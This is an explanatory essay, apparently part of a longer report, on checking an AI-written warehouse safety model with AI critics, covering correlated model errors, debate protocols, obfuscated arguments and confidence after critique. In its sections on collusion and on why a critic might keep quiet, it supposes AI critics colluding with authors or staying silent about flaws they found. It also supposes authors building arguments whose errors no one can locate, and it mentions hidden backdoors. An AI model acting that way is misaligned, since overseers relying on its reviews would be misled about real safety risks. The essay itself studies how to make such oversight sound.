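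A judge should mark a warning that nobody can test yet as "unresolved", with no reward and no charge. But if objections are free, critics may flood the owner with them, as happened to curl. A small charge for the engineer's time would reduce the flood, but it would also discourage critics from raising slow or rare hazards, because they could only lose by doing so. The owner could refund the charge when a warning names something that would settle it later, such as a camera that measures how fast workers move. This rewards the critic for making a hazard measurable, which a judge can assess now. The refund doesn't help with hazards that nobody knows how to measure. For those, the owner has to decide how many hours of an engineer's time to spend on warnings that may never be resolved.

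## Do several competing critics find more than one?

Several critics usually find more flaws than one, but the gain is smaller than their number suggests, because AI systems tend to miss the same things. The gain also depends on what makes them competitors. The warehouse's owner could set up a competition in three ways:

- **Opposed rewards:** a critic gains when the author loses. This should give it a reason to search hard and report what it finds.
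- **Different developers:** models from different companies should have different blind spots, and less reason to go easy on each other's work.
- **Different training or information:** one critic might specialise in accident reports, while another reads the vehicle's logs but not the author's reasoning. Each should notice things that the other can't.

Opposed rewards do not guarantee that an author and a critic have different knowledge. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the two had opposed rewards but were the same model, so any gap in the model's knowledge affected both.

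### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes an ambitious case for having AI systems check one another, most recently in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). A common objection is that very capable systems would collude against their users. Drexler answers that collusion is much harder among many systems with different histories and opposed roles than among a few similar ones, especially if the systems have few ways to communicate, don't deal with each other repeatedly, and a single defector can ruin the plan. Developers already have practical reasons to build systems that way. People could then get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

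The argument suits the review of a single document, because one critic is enough to reveal a flaw. If one critic in five reports the wet floor and attaches a witness, the engineer can check the claim whatever the other four report.

Sceptics reply that if 20 systems much cleverer than their designers could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way the designers hadn't foreseen. Drexler responds that dismissing a promising approach takes "something like a theorem", not general claims about smart entities. That is fair, but nobody has proved that any particular group of systems won't collude either. More specific objections are that copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other, and that real diversity may be hard to get because the leading language models learned from much of the same text. Some people who accept the argument for large, carefully designed groups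 still expect collusion between two very capable systems with no other constraints, as in a simple debate.

Critics that share a blind spot will miss the same flaws even if they don't collude. Drexler's case therefore depends on how different the systems are, which researchers can measure.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

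similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64 per cent and pick the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent, so they would agree on about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 83 per cent, their similarity is (0.83 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.5. A similarity of zero would mean that their mistakes were unrelated. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

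Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions and don't show why the mistakes converge.

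Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. This figure was about two percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than five points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Choosing a critic from another company may therefore add less independence than an owner would expect.

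Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. They were right about 92 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40), but the correlation between frontier models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A weak critic might therefore catch something the strong ones miss, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so the engineer would need a witness for each objection.

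The cases that matter most for a group of critics are those in which every member is wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and those people were also divided on some questions, so not all 51 are clear mistakes.

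Models' judgements about the world may be even more alike. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Guessing whether workers will start to run under a new manager is more like forecasting than like checking a proof.

Lowering the correlation between critics' errors doesn't always help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. It depends on each model's error rate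 as well as on the correlation, so pairing a model with a less accurate one can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that doesn't need the right answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the vehicle stops within three metres" and "the vehicle needs more than three metres". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim.

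Review by models from other developers is still better than self-review. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on all seven tests, agreement between different models picked out right answers better than one model checking its own candidate answers.

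### What does a second reviewer add?

Most of these studies measure verdicts, but a critic has to find specific flaws. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 items. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by a fresh copy of Opus and one by another company's model together found 56.7 per cent.

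Part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work. Still, the models found partly different errors. Two Claude reviews shared 52 per cent of their combined findings, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models. This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from one small experiment, and the records held only transcribed findings, so Song couldn't check the Claude results against raw output.

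Adding more models eventually stops helping. After 40 readings by six model families, 32 of Dong's 110 defective programs remained unflagged. As before, most of these seemed to have ambiguous problem statements. Changing the instructions helped find more defects without more readings. When Dong told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the number of defective programs it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also seemed to rise, by about 12 percentage points.

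### The same model with a fresh start

A critic can have seen different information from the author, even if both are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that this can work because the critic examines finished work, has a narrower task, and can look up evidence for one doubtful claim.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on research-level mathematics. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote and revised a proof, and another criticised each version. The critic remembered earlier rounds, but a new copy with no memory replaced it every three rounds. The system returned a proof as finished only if a fresh critic accepted it. In FirstProof, a contest with ten unpublished problems, referees judged six of the system's proofs correct, with at most minor revisions needed.

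Three of the problems show how the critics could succeed or fail:

| Problem | What the critics did | What the referees decided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The critic with a memory accepted seven versions; fresh critics rejected all seven | Incomplete, needing major revisions |
| 8 | A critic accepted the proof | Wrong: it relied on a claim that the cited papers didn't prove |
| 3 | The critic rejected every version | Correct apart from minor revisions |

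On problem 10, the critics were copies of one model, so the history probably made the difference. A critic that has seen an author answer its objections may start judging whether the author has dealt with them instead of whether the proof works. But this is only one problem, and a critic that rejected everything would have looked just as good on it. The result on problem 3 shows the downside of such strictness.

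Schmitt and colleagues later gave the wrong proof from problem 8 to GPT-5.5 Pro again. It partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised that a substantial part was missing only after seeing a human solution. Another copy of the model could easily underestimate the problem in the same way.

A fresh start also doesn't correct a misreading of the question. On a separate set of open problems, 2 of the 21 answers that experts reviewed solved an easier problem than the one posed. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic shares the author's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to object. Similarly, a critic that is a copy of the AI that wrote the warehouse specification would probably overlook falling pallets too. ProofCouncil consulted models from three developers, but as advisers to the author, so the contest didn't test whether a mixed group of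 critics would do better.

### Critics with different jobs

An owner can also tell each critic to look for a different kind of error. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a financial analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI. One critic checks code, another checks charts, and a third checks whether the final output meets the user's request. Any of them can send work back, and they run on models from different companies than the systems they check.

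Of 522 sessions with customers, 130 passed at the first attempt. Another 337 passed after the code critic had sent work back, 7 after the chart critic had, and 7 after the output critic had. Users rejected the remaining 41, or 7.9 per cent. The code critic accounted for almost all of the recoveries. Some of these may have been false alarms, which the company didn't measure, because a session counts as a recovery even if the first version was correct.

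Vijayaraghavan and colleagues assume that the layers of critics fail independently, but their calculation doesn't test this. They multiply the share of sessions that needed a critic by each layer's miss rate and get 7.8 per cent, which matches the share that users rejected. Each miss rate is a fraction of the sessions left by the previous layer, so the product has to match whether or not the failures are independent. The critics also examined different outputs, so the result is weak evidence of how several critics would do on one document.

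*PRISM* (2026) gives a closer example, in which four human reviewers and an AI reviewer read the same research paper. Together, the humans found 14 valid flaws, half of them in the design of the experiments. The AI reviewer also found 14, including limits on where the results would apply, and none of them overlapped with the humans' 14. This single case suggests that a person may be a more useful second critic than another language model. For the warehouse, the obvious choice is someone who works there.

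### Why might a critic keep quiet?

A critic could also notice a flaw and not report it. The owner might have given the critic a reason to stay silent, for example by scoring author and critic together on how soon the vehicle enters service. A critic that expects to be the author next time could gain if critics are usually lenient. Copies of one model could share an aim that the flawed document serves. The experiments above did not test for deliberate silence, which looks the same from outside as a failure to notice.

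Zero-sum rewards discourage a critic from colluding with the author to hide a flaw. If hiding it gains the author 10 points, the critic loses 10, so no deal can leave both with more points. If they shared a reward, both could gain from the critic's silence.

This reasoning covers only the points. A system that also values something outside the contest might accept a lower score to get it, and training with a reward doesn't guarantee that the system values only the points. The contest also stops being zero-sum once effort counts against the participants, because the author and the critic can both benefit from doing careless work. With a third participant, two can gain while the other loses, even when the points always add up to zero.

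Adding critics makes it harder for a flaw to go unreported, provided that each critic has its own incentive to report it, since a shared reward would invite the free-riding described earlier. Ten copies of one model may all make the same choice, so the owner should count them as one critic for this purpose. Planted flaws can expose a critic that never reports anything, but a critic that reports the planted flaws may still withhold others it finds. Braking tests and vacuity checks don't depend on critics reporting what they find, so the owner should run them even when every critic approves the model.

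## Can a model contain a flaw that no critic can locate?

A critic can know that a world model is wrong without knowing which part is wrong. If the vehicle hits a dummy in a test that the model predicts it will pass, at least one of the model's several hundred assumptions is false, but the collision doesn't show which. Researchers working on debate encountered this problem when they looked for ways to let a judge with little time settle very long arguments.

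### How recursive debate works

In recursive debate, the author splits a claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to attack, and the author splits that one in turn. They stop when a subclaim is small enough for the judge to check.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose the author says there are 169, with 95 below 500 and 74 above. The critic points to the upper half, which contains only 73. The author then has to split that half, and after at most ten rounds the two sides disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, would take only 300 rounds.

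Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation by a circuit of logic gates. The author writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one that is wrong. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify the gate and three more to check its output against its two inputs.

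These results assume that both sides have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the critic has to know how many primes each half contains, but nobody can count the primes among 2³⁰⁰ numbers one by one. Debate greatly shortens the judge's work but not the critic's.

### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people took the place of the AI systems. Debaters who knew physics argued over problems such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

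Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to counter most of them. In one example, which Barnes described in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one place, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the critic question a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Since people can't be copied, the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

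The team found no remedy for long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

### Why the critic can't name the false step

One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and there is no known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest author claiming that it is prime chooses some number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which.

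Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the critic could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They also give a recipe that works for any false claim. Let F be "the vehicle always stops in time", which the critic knows is false because of the collision with the dummy. The author picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, such as "the sealed brake controller never skips a command". The argument then has two steps:

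1. A
2. If A, then F

If A is true, the second step is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first step is false and the second is true, since in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So exactly one step is false, and the critic can't say which without working out whether A is true.

The author can then defend each step in the same way, with two more unsettled statements, B and C. In this table, the arrow means "if … then":

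| What is really the case | B → A | (B → A) → A | C → (A → F) | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |

Again, exactly one step is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error.

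The judge can hardly distinguish an honest argument from a false one of the same length, because nearly every step that anyone checks is correct in both. The critic's objection doesn't help, because an honest critic of the false argument can only say that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic of a sound argument can say the same.

A critic may sense that an argument takes an unnatural route. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her if it avoided the usual shortcut of using energy, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. A critic's sense of what is natural comes from experience with many problems, so it is hard to justify to a judge who lacks that experience.

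The evidence for all this is thin. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not firmly established the problem by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and concluded from reading them that a practised debater could produce them in general.

### One wrong module in 200

Suppose AI systems have written the warehouse model as 200 modules, which cover tyre wear, sensor delay, how workers walk and so on. Every module looks plausible, but one is wrong. If an engineer needs four hours per module, checking them all takes 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

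A model of a physical system has an advantage over an argument about physics, because people can measure the system itself. If the engineer could test any half of the modules against measurements, eight tests would be enough to find one wrong module among as many as 256. But this fails if the modules make predictions only in combination. If the engineer can measure only the total stopping distance, an error in the tyre module can look the same as an error in the floor module.

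Someone might also hide a flaw on purpose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State. Legislators passed them without realising how much power a few phrases gave him. Moses knew which phrases mattered, and an opposing lawyer of equal skill could have found them, so a strong critic is a good defence against this sort of hiding.

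With an obfuscated argument, even the author doesn't know where the error is, so neither a copy of the author acting as critic nor a full confession would locate it. The author may still have built the argument deliberately, by choosing claims that nobody could settle. But an error that nobody can locate can also arise by accident in any model that is too long to follow, just as mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years. Training could also encourage such errors unintentionally. If an author loses reward only for the errors that critics locate, training will tend to remove those and leave the rest.

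### Writing out every step

One reply is to stop splitting claims and require the author to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic then names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that for a transcript of *T* steps, the honest side needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They also proved that the number of questions for human judges does not depend on the transcript's length.

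This avoids obfuscation because the critic can read every step. A module for floor friction would have to include the source of the value, the method used to measure it, and the reason the measurement applies to this floor.

The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In the more realistic version, the author states how likely a person is to agree with each step. For example, the author might give a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares the results.

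Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long transcript, so the theorem needs a limit on their effect. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than *K*δ for some constant *K*. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² but doesn't depend on the length of the transcript. When *K* is 1, the protocol as written would have the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs of this kind seldom give the lowest number possible, so a practical version might need far fewer.

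The larger difficulty is the length of the transcript. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts that people can't follow, and the version that people can check may be much longer. If the AI needs 10,000 steps and the checkable version needs the square of that, the author has to write 100 million steps and the critic has to read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that some calculations may have no human-checkable version of manageable length.

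### Making the author find the critic's mistake

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims, but the critic no longer has to find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the protocol, which was first published in 2025. The author (the "prover") splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic (the "estimator") gives the probability that each is true. The author then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

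The author's payoff in that round is

± (verdict − critic's probability)

where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the sign is plus if the author said "too low" and minus if the author said "too high". The critic loses whatever the author gains.

In a single round with the 200 modules, one module is wrong and neither side knows which, so the critic gives each a 99.5 per cent chance of being right. If the author picks a module and says "too low", it gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The author could gain 0.995 by picking the wrong module and saying "too high", but that would reveal the flaw.

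The author also has a chance of receiving a starting reward, and that chance rises with the probability the critic gave the author's overall answer. The critic can't call every answer improbable, because each round also compares its estimate for the current claim with its estimates for the subclaims. If the critic gives a correct module only a 60 per cent chance of being right, an honest author can pick that module, say "too low" and gain 0.4.

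The main theorem has two halves. In both, *d* is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- **Completeness:** if an honest author can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, the author earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful the critic is.
- **Soundness:** for every author there is a critic that keeps the author's average payoff to at most the share of its answers that are right, divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin. This critic needs only moderately more computing power than the author, and the argument doesn't have to be stable.

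With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest author receives a payoff of at least 1/256 per debate, while one that is wrong half the time receives at most about 1/512. An author trained to increase its payoff should therefore learn to give correct answers.

The soundness result has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular model. The critic's strategy depends on the author's, so training has to keep updating the critic as the author changes. The bound on the critic's computing power also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so 200 modules would have to be divided into small groups over several levels. And the proof that a good critic exists relies on a method that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers.

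### Refusing a model without finding its flaw

Someone can refuse to rely on a model without knowing where it is wrong. If each of 200 modules has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the 99 per cent is accurate, that a single wrong module spoils the model, and that the modules fail independently. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the modules can only be wrong together, because of a shared misunderstanding, the chance that they are all right is 99 per cent. If exactly two modules are always wrong and nobody knows which two, each module still has a 99 per cent chance of being right, but the chance that they are all right is zero.

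Prover-estimator debate doesn't assume independence. The critic gives a probability for every combination of right and wrong subclaims, so it can express any of these cases, including one where each module is very likely right but the model as a whole is certainly wrong. The protocol has no threshold at which a model fails. Payoffs depend on the critic's probabilities, and the author can challenge those probabilities.

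### What the stability condition excludes

But a critic could make the same claim about a model in which all 200 modules are right, saying that one unknown module is wrong and that each has a 99.5 per cent chance of being right. The honest author would lose the starting payment because of this false claim, and could gain only 0.005 by picking any one module. The stability condition excludes arguments like this from the completeness result.

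An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. A model that needs all 200 of its modules to be correct has ρ = 200, since an error rate of 0.5 per cent per module can make the model wrong every time if no two modules are wrong at once.

Majority votes can be much more stable. Suppose 66 of 99 braking tests show that the floor has enough grip, and the author goes by the majority result. At least 17 of those 66 tests, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 tests showed enough grip, a single wrong one would overturn it, and ρ would be 50.

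When an argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it, even if the argument is correct and both sides know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. They suggest giving mathematical proofs, which do depend on every step, to a proof checker such as Lean and debating only the less exact claims.

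The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition limited changes in the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits changes in the chance that each subclaim is true when those answers are not given. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, if exactly one of 200 modules is wrong, the last one has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, but it is certain to be wrong once the other 199 are known to be right. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the first.

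In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues). The critic can win by showing that the author's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. If the author's claim is false, each pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim, so the critic catches the author with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* in a debate with *d* levels.

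If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, as in the braking tests, and there are three levels, the full argument ends in 970,299 small claims. With ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so 300 debates would expose it with a probability of about 99 per cent, and a person would judge at most 300 small claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

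Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do fundamentally better. For the model that needs all 200 modules, the critic has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the flawed one, the same as a random spot check. Changing the debate's rules can't improve on this without some further assumption, so surviving critique can justify only limited confidence in such a model.

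All of this is theory so far. The July 2026 paper still treats training experiments with language models as future work, and the October paper reports none. Google DeepMind's debate experiment with mathematics problems didn't test either protocol, because it didn't involve splitting claims.

### How should a model be written?

A safety proof normally needs all of its assumptions, so the stability condition excludes a proof with 200 uncertain ones. Limiting the risk of any false assumption to at most 1 per cent, however the errors are linked, would require each assumption to have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false.

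Authors can reduce the risk that an assumption is false by claiming less. For example, "the friction is between 0.3 and 0.8" is more likely to be true than "the friction is 0.7", but with the wider range, the verifier may only be able to prove that the vehicle is safe at lower speeds.

Repeating measurements helps less than it seems to. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that a judge can rely on spot checks instead of a second AI system if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. If at least 5 per cent of the answers must be wrong to change the result, 90 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding a wrong answer when the result has changed, however many answers there are. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be given this property through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer.

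In the warehouse, engineers could estimate each of the 200 modules three times and take the majority. If each estimate were right 99 per cent of the time and all errors were independent, the chance that every module was right would rise from 13 to about 94 per cent. But two wrong estimates of the same module would still make the model wrong, and AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Tripling the estimates also slightly worsens the measure of stability, ρ, which allows for the worst pattern of errors and rises from 200 to 300.

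A better way to lower ρ is to design the warehouse so that people stay safe even if whole modules fail. Suppose the vehicle has a camera that triggers the brakes, a bumper that cuts the power on contact, and a top speed too low to injure anyone, any one of which is enough to prevent an injury. The claim that nobody gets hurt then has ρ = 1, so it is at least as likely to be true as the least reliable of the three. The engineers would still have to check that a wet floor or a power surge couldn't defeat all three at once, and that the list of ways to get hurt is complete.

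Authors should also write modules that people can test separately. If the tyre module predicts grip on a test rig and the brake module predicts braking force, an engineer can measure each without running the whole vehicle. A critic that has found only that the total stopping distance is wrong can then use those measurements to look for the cause.

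## How much confidence does surviving critique justify?

When critics search a model and find nothing wrong, how much this should reassure the owner depends mainly on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one.

Suppose 30 per cent of the models that an AI author writes contain a serious flaw, and a critic finds a flaw in 80 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed. The critic catches 240 of them and passes the other 60, along with the 700 sound models. So 60 of the 760 models that pass are flawed, or 7.9 per cent. In general, if π is the probability of a serious flaw before the search and *d* is the critic's recall, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

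π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*)

A second critic with the same recall, whose misses are unrelated to the first critic's, would catch 48 of the remaining 60 flawed models, leaving 12 among 712, or 1.7 per cent. If the second critic misses exactly the same flaws as the first, it passes all 60 and the figure stays at 7.9 per cent.

| Critics who found nothing | Unrelated misses | Identical blind spots | Unrelated misses, but a quarter of flawed models have flaws no critic can find |
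|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | 7.9% | Never below 9.7% |

In the last column, each critic finds 80 per cent of the detectable flaws, but 75 of the 1,000 models have flaws that no critic can find. Even with unlimited criticism, 775 models would pass, including those 75. An obfuscated argument could hide a flaw from every critic, as could a variable that never changed in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention that a trained network could have a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A world model that is a trained network could contain one.

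Real groups of AI critics probably fall between the first two columns, because different models' errors are correlated. Their recall may also be far below 80 per cent. Suppose a critic of warehouse models did as well as Dong's auditor after eight readings, objecting to 30 per cent of flawed models and 16 per cent of sound ones. Then 210 of the 300 flawed models would pass, as would 588 of the 700 sound ones. About 26 per cent of the models that passed would be flawed, only slightly less than the 30 per cent before the critique.

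The chance that a flaw remains also depends on the starting probability, π. If 60 per cent of the author's models were flawed, a clean report from the critic with 80 per cent recall would still leave a 23 per cent chance of a flaw. The owner can estimate π from the author's earlier models, but such records go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is under 0.4 per cent per decade. An AI author could improve faster than bridge builders did, or do much worse when it first models a warehouse with a cold store.

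### Estimating recall and the flaws that remain

The owner can estimate *d* by planting flaws. If the critic finds 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would then be between about 2 and 16 per cent. Finding 160 out of 200 would narrow that to between about 6 and 10 per cent. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the estimate of *d* will tend to be too high, and planting more of them won't correct it.

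Planted flaws can also help estimate how many flaws remain after the author repairs the ones critics found. If a critic finds 16 of 20 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there were probably about 15 natural flaws, of which three remain.

Another method uses the overlap between two critics, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one critic finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first critic found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests a recall of two-thirds. If its 20 flaws are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30:

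total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The critics found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The judge first has to throw out false objections and decide when two differently worded objections describe the same flaw.

The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both critics to find. Suppose the documents contain 20 wrong numbers and 20 omitted variables, and each critic has a 90 per cent chance of finding each wrong number but a 10 per cent chance of finding each omitted variable. On average, each critic finds 20 flaws, and about 16 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 24. Together the critics have already found almost that many, so the owner would conclude that hardly any remain, when about 16 do.

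Two experiments with planted errors show how large this bias can be. Of Dong's 140 faulty data tables, the checking program caught 92, the AI auditor caught 65, and both caught 45, so the formula gives 133, close to the true number. Song's reviewers, two fresh copies of Claude, were much more alike. Together they found about 64 of 150 errors, and roughly half of those were found by both. If each found about the same number, the formula gives about 71, less than half the true total. Critics who specialise in different flaws cause the opposite error, because they overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

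Good-Turing estimation answers a slightly different question, which is how likely the next observation is to be something new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

In fuzzing, an observation is a test run and a kind might be a path through the program. If 20 paths have each come up exactly once in a million runs, the next run has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking a new path. The chance that the next run reveals a bug that lies only on untried paths is at most the same. The same calculation applies to critics. If they have made 50 valid objections, including repeats, and five flaws have each come up only once, the next valid objection has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new flaw.

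When repeated critique turns up few new defects, this shows only that more searching of the same kind would probably find little. In Dong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did eight readings at a setting that makes a model's answers vary very little. Counting only serious objections, the eighth reading added just 0.23 percentage points to recall, which was still only 3.6 per cent. The gain was small because the model kept giving the same verdicts, even though most of the defects had not been found.

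### Adding the doubt to the guarantee

The warehouse proof puts the risk of a collision at no more than 1 in 10,000 per trip if the model is right. If δ is the remaining probability that the model is wrong, the overall risk is at most

(1 − δ) × (proved risk) + δ × (risk if the model is wrong)

Suppose two independent critics have brought δ down to 1.7 per cent. The proof doesn't cover the case where the model is wrong, so the only safe value for the risk in that case is 1. The overall limit is then about 1.71 per cent, or 1 in 58, and nearly all of it comes from δ, the doubt about the model. A stronger proof that lowered the proved risk to 1 in a million would reduce the limit only to 1.70 per cent, whereas halving δ would roughly halve it.

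That limit is very pessimistic, because few flaws would make a vehicle hit someone on every trip. The risk was about 1 in 900 on the worse of the two wet floors described earlier. If every possible flaw were about that bad, the overall risk would be 1.2 in 10,000, only slightly above the proved figure. The chance that the model is wrong adds more than the proved risk only if the collision risk under a wrong model is above about 1 in 170. The owner therefore needs to know both how likely a missed flaw is and how much harm it could do.

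The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If a company had 1,000 warehouses, each with a separately written model, about 17 models would be wrong. If all the warehouses used one model, there would be a 98.3 per cent chance that none had the flaw and a 1.7 per cent chance that all did.

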